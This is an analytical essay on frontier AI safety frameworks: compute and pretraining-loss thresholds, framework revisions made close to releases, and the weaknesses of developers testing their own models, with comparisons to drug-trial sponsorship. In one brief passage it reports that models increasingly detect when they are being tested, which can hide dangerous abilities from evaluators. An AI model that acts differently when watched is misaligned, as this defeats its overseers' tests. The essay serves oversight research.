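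Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of what was missing from each framework already existed in another company's. The gap between best practice and the median was widest in governance (75% against 20%) and narrowest in risk analysis (39% against 17%). This makes sense if companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but have to invent much of their risk analysis.

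Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most also said only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. The graders found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They also found that when a company published no log of its changes, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

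Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than its document promises, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not measure how safe it was compared with a nuclear power station. They looked mainly for whether a commitment was present, and their scoring involved judgment. They also graded the Anthropic text that preceded the rewrite of February 2026. The low scores are still informative about whether an outsider could catch a company breaking its word, because that depends on what the text says.

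*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to repair the vagueness by translating the companies' wording into a common unit. For misuse, that unit is expected harm per year. Along each route to an attack, expected harm is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it, added up over all routes. The paper then multiplies the result by a factor for the way the developer releases the model. Access through a public interface counts as 1, restricted access as less, and open weights can count as more, because anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards.

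In this made-up example, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year by one route, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for an expected harm of $100 million. A new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, which adds $125 million and brings the expected harm to $225 million. If restricting access to trusted customers multiplies the added harm by 0.2, it falls to $25 million. If publishing the weights multiplies it by 3, it rises to $375 million. Under a $200 million limit on added harm, the developer could offer the model through its own interface but not publish the weights. The calculation makes explicit an assumption that a phrase like "severe scale" hides, so an auditor could dispute it.

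The method depends on highly uncertain inputs. Anterola and colleagues assume that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in losses worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and their success rates and release factors are illustrative guesses. They conclude that a common floor for cyber risk is feasible at about the level of OpenAI's High threshold, but not yet at Critical. In biology, they found too little evidence to support any number, although all of the companies already make decisions under a biological threshold. For automated AI research, they propose measuring the rate of progress, establishing its trend, and checking whether a model breaks that trend, instead of estimating expected harm. They argue that this approach would already cover the language of all three companies.

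A common minimum standard would limit each developer's freedom to choose a convenient threshold. It would do little to limit their freedom to interpret results unless outsiders could also audit those results. The paper leaves enforcement to an oversight body that does not yet exist.

### The 10^26 line

A legislature can define a threshold by the amount of computation used in training instead of by adjectives. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year fell below this threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026)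 attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

If the figures cover all the training the statute counts, those models are not frontier models in California, however capable they are. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figures include the later stages of training. The statute's duties for frontier models would then not apply to those models, so Anthropic would not have to publish the statutory report when it released one or tell the state about a critical safety incident involving it. The statute also requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but it ties that framework to frontier models, so breaking a promise about a smaller model might bring no statutory penalty.

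Anthropic may still be covered by the law, because the statute calls a company a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. Releasing smaller models later doesn't change that. "Most" also implies that some of the year's models used more computation, and a commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Mythos and Fable were among them. Staying below the threshold doesn't show that Anthropic designed its models to avoid regulation, since efficient training saves money and Anthropic's own Risk Reports cover every model it releases to the public, however much computation was used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, so a model below California's threshold can still exceed the EU's.

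A model's operation count can change after release. A model that took 0.7 × 10^26 operations to pretrain and 0.2 × 10^26 to refine totals 0.9 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. If the developer later adds a round of reinforcement learning that takes another 0.2 × 10^26, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the modified version is a frontier model. When a small model is trained on a large one's answers, a process called distillation, the statute doesn't specify whether the large model's computation counts towards the small one's total. A developer that interpreted this omission in its own favor could train one enormous model for internal use, which the statute would cover, and sell smaller models distilled from it, which might not be covered.

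The legislature wrote this threshold, so it is not self-exempting in the way a framework can be. But the developer holds the records that show whether a model exceeds it. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude had typically been too high. Outsiders who relied on those estimates would have thought the statute covered models it did not.

A fixed compute threshold also covers less as training methods improve. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation by two thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train this year will take 10^26 next year and no longer be covered, because the statute requires *more than* that amount. SB 53 addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

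The statute sets a number but still lets developers write the content of their rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends this approach because the companies hold much of the expertise, provided that government can verify their claims. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations that would go further. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development, and gain the power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The legislature has not yet acted on them.

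### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a threshold closer to ability than computation is. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in a huge body of text. If it gives the correct token *i* a probability pᵢ, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's scores and argued that developers should compare models by this measure and base shared safety standards on it.

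The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Between those two points, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50%, but he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross the first until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. One candidate for that milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

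The recent trend makes this urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to the scores and found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. However, the test set is small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, though he doubts it.

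Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve in reply, but he objected to a limit based on loss because loss does not measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning after pretraining. By his figures, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to the still later o3, which scores 149 with roughly the same loss. Kaplan warns that if developers capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain ability. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance suddenly when the limit was lifted.

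He also pointed out that the companies' scales don't match, since each measures loss on its own private code. The scores could mislead even on the same text, because Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. The one that divides it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90 per token, and the one that divides it into 1,250 scores 0.72. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but each company would still be testing on its own private code.

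Pachocki concedes much of this. He lists the difficulty of comparing companies, advances outside pretraining, the loose relation between a loss score and any particular danger, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. For instance, a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a loss limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

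That seems right compared with existing thresholds, since a developer can argue indefinitely about whether assistance is "meaningful" but not about whether 0.69 is less than 0.70. The proposal moves the discretion to choosing the test data and judging whether monitoring has improved enough to meet the milestone. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's essays name no outsider to check either decision. Kaplan's reply suggests embedding evaluators in the companies. An outsider who could run every company's model on the same secret text would remove most of the difficulty of comparing them, but not the difficulty with reinforcement learning.

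### Changes made close to a release

All these thresholds share a weakness if the developer can change them when they become inconvenient. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended the security standard that the model was about to require. The standard sets out which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The earlier text included Anthropic's own employees. The new one left out the employees best placed to steal the weights, because its exception for "sophisticated insiders" covered those with any access to the systems that process the weights, as Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research pointed out.

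Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement and then announced that it was in compliance. Anthropic treated the change as minor. The new text is defensible because stopping trusted engineers from copying something they work with every day is extremely hard, and an unattainable standard is not useful. But Anthropic could have made that argument six months earlier. Because of the timing, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had corrected the standard or lowered it to fit its existing security.

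The February 2026 rewrite changed the policy's central commitment. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 replaced this promise with the conditional commitment to delay, which depends on Anthropic's lead or on its rivals' precautions. The company was open about the change and explained its reasons at length. The main one was competition, which Kaplan also cited in an interview with *Time*.

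OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat in April 2025. Under its updated framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Outsiders can check the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions.

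A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without such safeguards, as long as Anthropic admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind gives itself no permission this explicit, but it says in its framework that its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations do something similar.

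Clauses like these rely on marginal risk, the amount that one more careless release adds to the danger already present. Small additions compound. If five developers in turn each accept a release that raises the total risk by up to 10%, the total can rise by up to 61%, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. Yet each company can truthfully say that it made little difference. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this process, but does not stop it if the rival then applies a clause of its own.

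A developer can also change the meaning of its framework without changing the text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53, which had come into force a month earlier. In the nonprofit's reading, the framework required a model rated High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself might deceive users or sabotage work. It said OpenAI had released the model without them.

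OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. Based on indirect tests, it did not believe that the model had the second ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it, but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters intended, but OpenAI announced it when the model was ready for release, and it favored release. Courts often interpret an unclear term in a standard contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer and would otherwise benefit from its own bad drafting. No such rule applies to safety frameworks. If one did, OpenAI would have had to either amend the text openly before the release or add the safeguards.

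### The argument against pausing alone

The developers' main reason for keeping these exits is that a careful company that stops alone may only give its lead to a careless one. Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on several developers. The argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A company with a four-month lead can stop for three months and still be ahead. If it stops for a year, another developer leads for eight months, and that developer may have weaker safeguards and tell governments less about the dangers.

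The argument therefore still supports some pauses, either one no longer than the company's lead or one that begins when rivals accept the same limit. It also depends on the company being more careful than whoever overtakes it, which every developer can believe about itself. If they all sincerely believe it, none of them will pause.

A shared limit would stop each developer from deciding for itself how far competition excuses it from its own commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, rather than companies acting alone. Pachocki's common limits are a later attempt to solve the same problem.

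Yet developers sometimes apply a threshold that puts them at a competitive disadvantage without waiting for others, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and the August 2026 training pause on its own site. No rival had a matching threshold that would have required it to stop too. In a later essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they paused the training and evaluation of their top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief. OpenAI's statement of August 18 describes a pause that had already happened, so the essay may refer to a different pause or give an imprecise date for the same one.

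The wording of the threshold probably helped. The Critical threshold describes specific things a model can do to well-defended systems, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Staff who found that Astra might qualify could cite a written requirement to halt. Anthropic's threshold for automated research gives its staff much less to cite. But OpenAI also sets the standard for ending the halt. A company in a hurry could finish the specification in a week and resume development under the framework.

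### Delay as a remedy

An old solution to the timing problem in constitutional law is to let a rule's author change it but delay when the change takes effect. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a law changing the pay of senators and representatives cannot take effect until after the next election of representatives. James Madison proposed the amendment in 1789, and the states finished ratifying it in 1992. Congress still sets its own pay, but an election must take place before members can collect a raise they voted for, and some of them will have left office by then.

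Adrian Vermeule's "Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law", a 2001 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, gives the general theory of rules that restrain self-interest by making decision-makers uncertain how a decision will affect them. A legislator who knows that a law will help him next month votes for his own benefit, but one who cannot tell how it will affect him has more reason to consider whether it is a good law. Delay can create this uncertainty, as can requiring a rule to be general or to last a long time. Vermeule also recognised that people who cannot see how they would gain from a decision may put less effort into it or never make it.

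A framework could adopt the device by stating that a change that loosens a threshold or safeguard applies only to models whose training begins after the developer publishes the change, while a change that tightens one applies immediately. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards at a test score of 60, and a finished model scores 62. The developer concludes that the test is too sensitive and raises the threshold to 70. The developer may be right, and the higher threshold will apply to the next model, but this one still needs the safeguards.

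Delaying when a new threshold takes effect changes the incentives of the invented company in the first section. The company stood to gain $100 million, and changing the threshold before release reduced its loss on discovery from $400 million to $50 million. With the delay, the old threshold still applies at release, so a model that meets only the new one openly violates it. If the chance that outsiders notice and act stays at 0.9 and the loss returns to $400 million, the expected loss is $360 million. That exceeds the gain, so the threshold constrains the company again.

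Under the rule, Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the earlier security standard, leaving Anthropic to protect the weights from those insiders, postpone the release, or admit that it was falling short. The rule would not have applied to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because OpenAI amended nothing before the release. To cover such cases, a framework would have to treat any new interpretation that favors the developer as a loosening and delay it too.

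If the delay ran from the final tests, a developer could still anticipate a problem, because pretraining loss already allows it to forecast how strong a model will be. Running the delay from the start of training would only partly solve this, since a company plans its models well in advance and will have a fair idea of what the next one can do. Members of Congress can also predict whether they will benefit from their own decisions. About nine in ten House incumbents who run again usually win, so many who vote for a pay rise can expect to receive it. They are restrained partly because voters get to act before the rise takes effect. A developer that waits six months before using its looser threshold faces no election, so outsiders have time to object but no power to refuse.

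An automatic formula can also avoid a delay. In 1994 a federal appeals court held that yearly cost-of-living adjustments to congressional pay did not violate the 27th Amendment, because Congress had enacted the formula before an election and each adjustment merely carried it out. Similarly, OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals in 2025, so a later reduction in safeguards could count as applying an old rule, with no new amendment to delay. But the pay adjustment depends on a price index that Congress does not calculate, while OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions have been met.

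Delaying a rule change would sometimes keep a bad rule in force. Anthropic found that its three-month deadline for evaluations was making the tests worse, but with a delay, the deadline would still have applied to every model already in training. Waiting could also be dangerous if a required safeguard had a security flaw. A framework would need an exception for such cases, but if the developer could grant itself the exception, the delay would restrain it only when it was willing to wait.

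## Developers testing their own models

A threshold has no effect until someone tests which side of it a model is on, and that is usually the developer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with different safeguards, the company ran most of its tests in-house. A developer in this position can change a result substantially without writing anything false, because testing involves many choices that often have no single right answer.

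### One test, from task to system card

Before the September release, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats a model as past CB-2 if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The indicators Anthropic relied on included an RNA design problem it set with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company.

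The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed laboratory measurement. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018 Dyno has given the problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, telling them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a limit of one million tokens. It ran eight attempts and sent the output to Dyno, which graded it with the same rubric it had used for people. The sequences are unpublished, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

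Anthropic had set two thresholds for notable ability: an average score above the 75th percentile of human participants, and an average score above the best participant's. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both prediction and design. Its prediction scores also beat the 90th percentile, and one of the eight attempts beat the best participant. Anthropic concluded that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" on this kind of problem.

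Anthropic also concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. The two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic regards success on the RNA problem as necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient. It gave more weight to experts who had worked with the model and found it short of new ideas, poor at strategy and prone to mistakes that only a specialist would catch. That conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic could have reached a different one by testing differently.

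### Where the developer has a choice

The Dyno problem is a good test in several ways, but it covers only a few hours at a computer, whereas making a weapon would take a team months of laboratory work. Trials with people come closer to the real danger but cost far more. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers that had reported such a trial. That trial, with Claude Opus 4, had only eight to ten people in each group and gave them up to two days. A developer may also have paid for a test its model takes, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

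Developers also choose which tests to drop. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It plans to retire a test of whether models can evade DNA-synthesis screening, because it doubts that the results predict whether the designs would work. Both reasons are sensible. But once every new model does alarmingly well on a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, so the developer can always give a respectable reason for retiring it.

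Elicitation, the effort to draw out what a model can do, matters as much as the task. A model that refuses dangerous requests will score badly on a dangerous task even if it could do it easily. Anthropic therefore gave its experts a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. That version came from an earlier snapshot, a copy saved partway through training, and it still occasionally refused or underperformed. The weaknesses the experts found were Anthropic's main reason for deciding that the model had not crossed CB-2. However, Anthropic suspected that these weaknesses were more pronounced in this version than in the final model, and said this modestly lowered its confidence.

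Developers then choose how to combine the results. An average over eight attempts describes what a user can expect from one try, but an attacker who could tell a good design from a bad one would keep the best of the eight. With small groups, the choice between mean and median also matters. Three chemistry experts rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped them. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it a 0, so the median was 3 and the mean was 2.

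Anthropic recently added two measures to the RNA test because they distinguish recent models more clearly, but it still applies its thresholds for notable ability to the original measures. This was a good choice because it gives people less reason to suspect that Anthropic moved the thresholds to suit the result.

Finally, the developer decides which results to publish and how to interpret them. Anthropic left individual attempts that fell below the human median out of its graph of the RNA results. Hiding these failures makes the model look more capable, if anything. In a separate test of influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and measured their effect on simulated people. Those criticisms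 are fair, but they would have applied equally if the score had been reassuring.

No score on the RNA problem would have settled by itself whether the model had crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raised the same difficulty about the next model, which Anthropic released on November 9. In one exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but asked what higher number would have meant that it had.

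### How much computation to allow

The token budget for each attempt can substantially change a model's test results. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how frontier models' scores changed across budgets from low to very high. For its cybersecurity tasks, it estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The best current models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

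If a framework required stronger safeguards at an 8-hour horizon, the same model would be well below the threshold when tested with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one. A developer could truthfully report either result, and few readers would think to ask about the budget.

A fixed budget has this effect because the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so the budget runs out on the longest tasks, which usually matter most for danger. In one AISI exercise, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget under 30 million tokens. About 8% of the institute's narrower hacking tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more.

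Testing with small token budgets also understates how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At a 60% steeper rate, it would double about every 2.9 months.

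More computation does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suspects that the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On the RNA problem, a model can partly check its work, because it can test its predictions on sequences whose scores it knows but cannot measure a new design. Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by another model, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because the larger budget came with those reports, it is unclear how much the original limit had held the model back.

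Anthropic set the two-hour limit to roughly match the time people had. That makes the contest fair, but an attacker would not have to keep to the limit. Cost would not stop a serious attacker either, since 50 million output tokens cost $2,000 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A small token budget is not a sign of bad faith. AISI, which sells no models, used the 2.5-million-token limit until it learned how much the limit caused it to miss. But a developer has less incentive than a public institute to correct an underestimate of danger, because doing so may force it to delay a product.

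### The best of many scores

A developer that can test many versions of a model in private can choose which score the public sees. The best-documented case concerns ordinary quality scores. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, uses the votes to rank the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several versions there privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories in the period it studied.

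Singh and colleagues also had a stake in the leaderboard. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on it, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw a Cohere model less often than its rivals. They disclosed this. In an experiment, they entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

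LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. LMArena wrote that a policy it had published in March 2024 let any developer test as many versions as the site had room for. It attributed the 17-point gap between the identical entries to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each added only about 11 points, and that this gain faded as new votes came in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

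LMArena's objection to the study's simulation is strong. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from 10 versions in another. These figures cannot both be right, because testing more versions can only raise the expected top score. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed up two effects. A developer that tests 20 versions may pick one that is better, which is what a benchmark is meant to identify, or one that scored well by luck.

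But the answer addresses only part of the complaint. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first responses didn't address the low scores that companies could quietly discard. Those scores would have shown the public how good a company's models usually were. It also matters which version a company submits. In April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, not the one people could download.

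The effect of luck is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer has n independent scores for equally good versions, and each score is normally distributed around the true average μ with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the best score is

μ + cₙσ,

where cₙ is about 0.56 for two scores, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The identical entries in the experiment had margins of error of about 20 points, which corresponds to a σ of about 10. With that much noise, luck alone would add about 6 points to the better of two entries and about 20 points to the best of 27. Collecting four times as many votes would halve both figures, which is why LMArena, with more votes per model, got a smaller number.

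A developer that wants a low score can use the same freedom in the other direction. In an invented example, a framework requires stronger safeguards for models that score 60 or more on a test of dangerous ability. One model's true average is 62, so it should get the safeguards. Its score on any one run varies with the prompt, the model snapshot and chance, with a standard deviation of 4.

| Scores to choose from | Expected highest | Expected lowest | Chance that at least one is below 60 |
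|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 31% |
| 2 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 52% |
| 5 | 66.7 | 57.3 | 84% |
| 10 | 68.2 | 55.8 | 98% |

With five scores, the developer could advertise the model at about 67 and clear it for release at about 57. It could also arrive at a low score without deliberately choosing one, if it looked for errors in the test whenever a result came out above 60, fixed something plausible, and reran the test until the result looked right. If nobody looks as hard for errors behind the low scores, the final score will be too low, even though every correction was honest.

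When a test measures how dangerous a model is, the highest score is often the better guide. If scores vary because some prompts draw out more of the model's ability, the best prompt comes closest to showing what a determined attacker could do. But if they vary because the grading is unreliable, the highest score exaggerates the danger. A developer can find out which explanation is right by repeating the best attempt with a new grader.

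### Models that grade themselves

Developers now use AI models to grade many of their tests, because people cannot read the millions of words involved. The RNA problem did not need an AI grader, since Dyno could compare the answers with measured values. It is harder to judge whether a reply is honest or a plan is feasible, and a model that grades its own work may favor it.

This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they really are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for failing to separate justified preference from bias. To separate the two, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares a model's ranking of its own answer to a medical question with the ranking a panel of outside judges gives the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the panel did. Hiding the models' names made little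 difference, and the bias was about 8% smaller when the graders could see them.

The graders also favored answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favored their own. A developer that uses last year's model to grade this year's therefore gains little independence. Detailed marking criteria do not remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the bias with a ratio that is above 1 when a grader favors its own work. On coding problems, the ratio reached 1.88 for answers the grader recognized as its own.

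Such a bias would make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, in a test of ability, but safer in a test of behavior, where the grader decides whether replies were honest or harmless. Outside graders from several companies would help, although they might share other biases.

Models can also tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become more common and could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release. After GPT-6 Astra came out, the newsletter Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought the model's awareness of being tested made Apollo's results much less useful. Outside testers face this problem as much as developers do.

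### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has decades of evidence on what happens when a company studies its own product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

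Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show whether the two groups differed. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often.

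None of this proves fraud. The Cochrane review found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, handled missing patients or selectively reported outcomes. Sponsored studies were more often properly blinded, meaning that patients or researchers did not know who had received which treatment. Those checks would not catch a skilled forger, but sponsors also have many lawful ways to get favorable results. A company may pay for a large trial only when earlier work suggests the drug will succeed. It can also compare the drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the best existing treatment. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists other routes that the reviewers identified, including how studies frame the question, analyze the data and spin the conclusions.

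The reviewers attribute the gap to bias that the standard checks miss, and rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Some of the gap could reflect a better choice of drugs, but patients cannot easily tell how much of it comes from good judgment rather than a flattering comparison. Readers of a system card have the same problem and are probably worse off, because AI has far fewer than 8,000 comparable tests from which to estimate how much the sponsor affects results.

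### Registering a test in advance

Medicine's main remedy for selective reporting is pre-registration. Before the first patient enrols, the researchers file a public plan that states the main outcome, how many patients they need and how they will analyse the data. If they measure ten outcomes and only one looks good, a reader can check whether it was the main outcome in the plan. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005.

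Some evidence suggests that requiring researchers to register their plans works. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by an American public institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their plans, 2 did. Other changes over those years may explain part of the drop.

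Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the result. In a project published in 2019, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans, and 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. Openness does not remove the sponsor's advantage either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in about 80% of those with mixed funding. Results favored the sponsor in 90% of trials with a full protocol available and 84% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

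A developer could register a danger test in the same way. The plan would name the task, the model version, the token budget, the number of attempts, the measure and the score that triggers safeguards. The developer would also promise to publish every attempt. In the invented example above, committing to one score in advance would cut the chance of a result below 60 from 84% to 31%. Where a public plan might help attackers, the developer could deposit a sealed copy with a regulator. The developer should stay free to try harder after seeing the results, as long as the extra evidence could only raise the danger score.

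Registering a test plan in advance is easier to get around in AI than in medicine. A drug company can hardly run a large trial in secret before registering it, but a developer can run many tests in an afternoon and register a plan once it knows the results. To prevent this, the developer would have to file the plan before it had a model to test, and by the time the model was ready, the token budget and the tasks might be out of date. Registration also doesn't fix a bad test, since a plan that allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt will still miss anything that takes 30 million.

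### Why developers test their own models

Developers have good reasons to do most of this testing themselves. They have the helpful-only versions, the snapshots and the training records, and giving these to outsiders would create new opportunities for theft. They also know their models better than anyone. Anthropic relied most on its staff's extensive use of Mythos 5.1 in their daily work when it decided that the model could not replace its researchers. No outside tester could reproduce that experience in a few weeks.

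A model can be dangerous before release, so someone has to test it during training, when speed matters. Confidentiality also matters because a detailed account of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. But the same secrecy protects a developer from embarrassment. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic redacted many of its internal measures of how much AI is speeding up its research, so readers cannot judge whether those measures support its conclusion.

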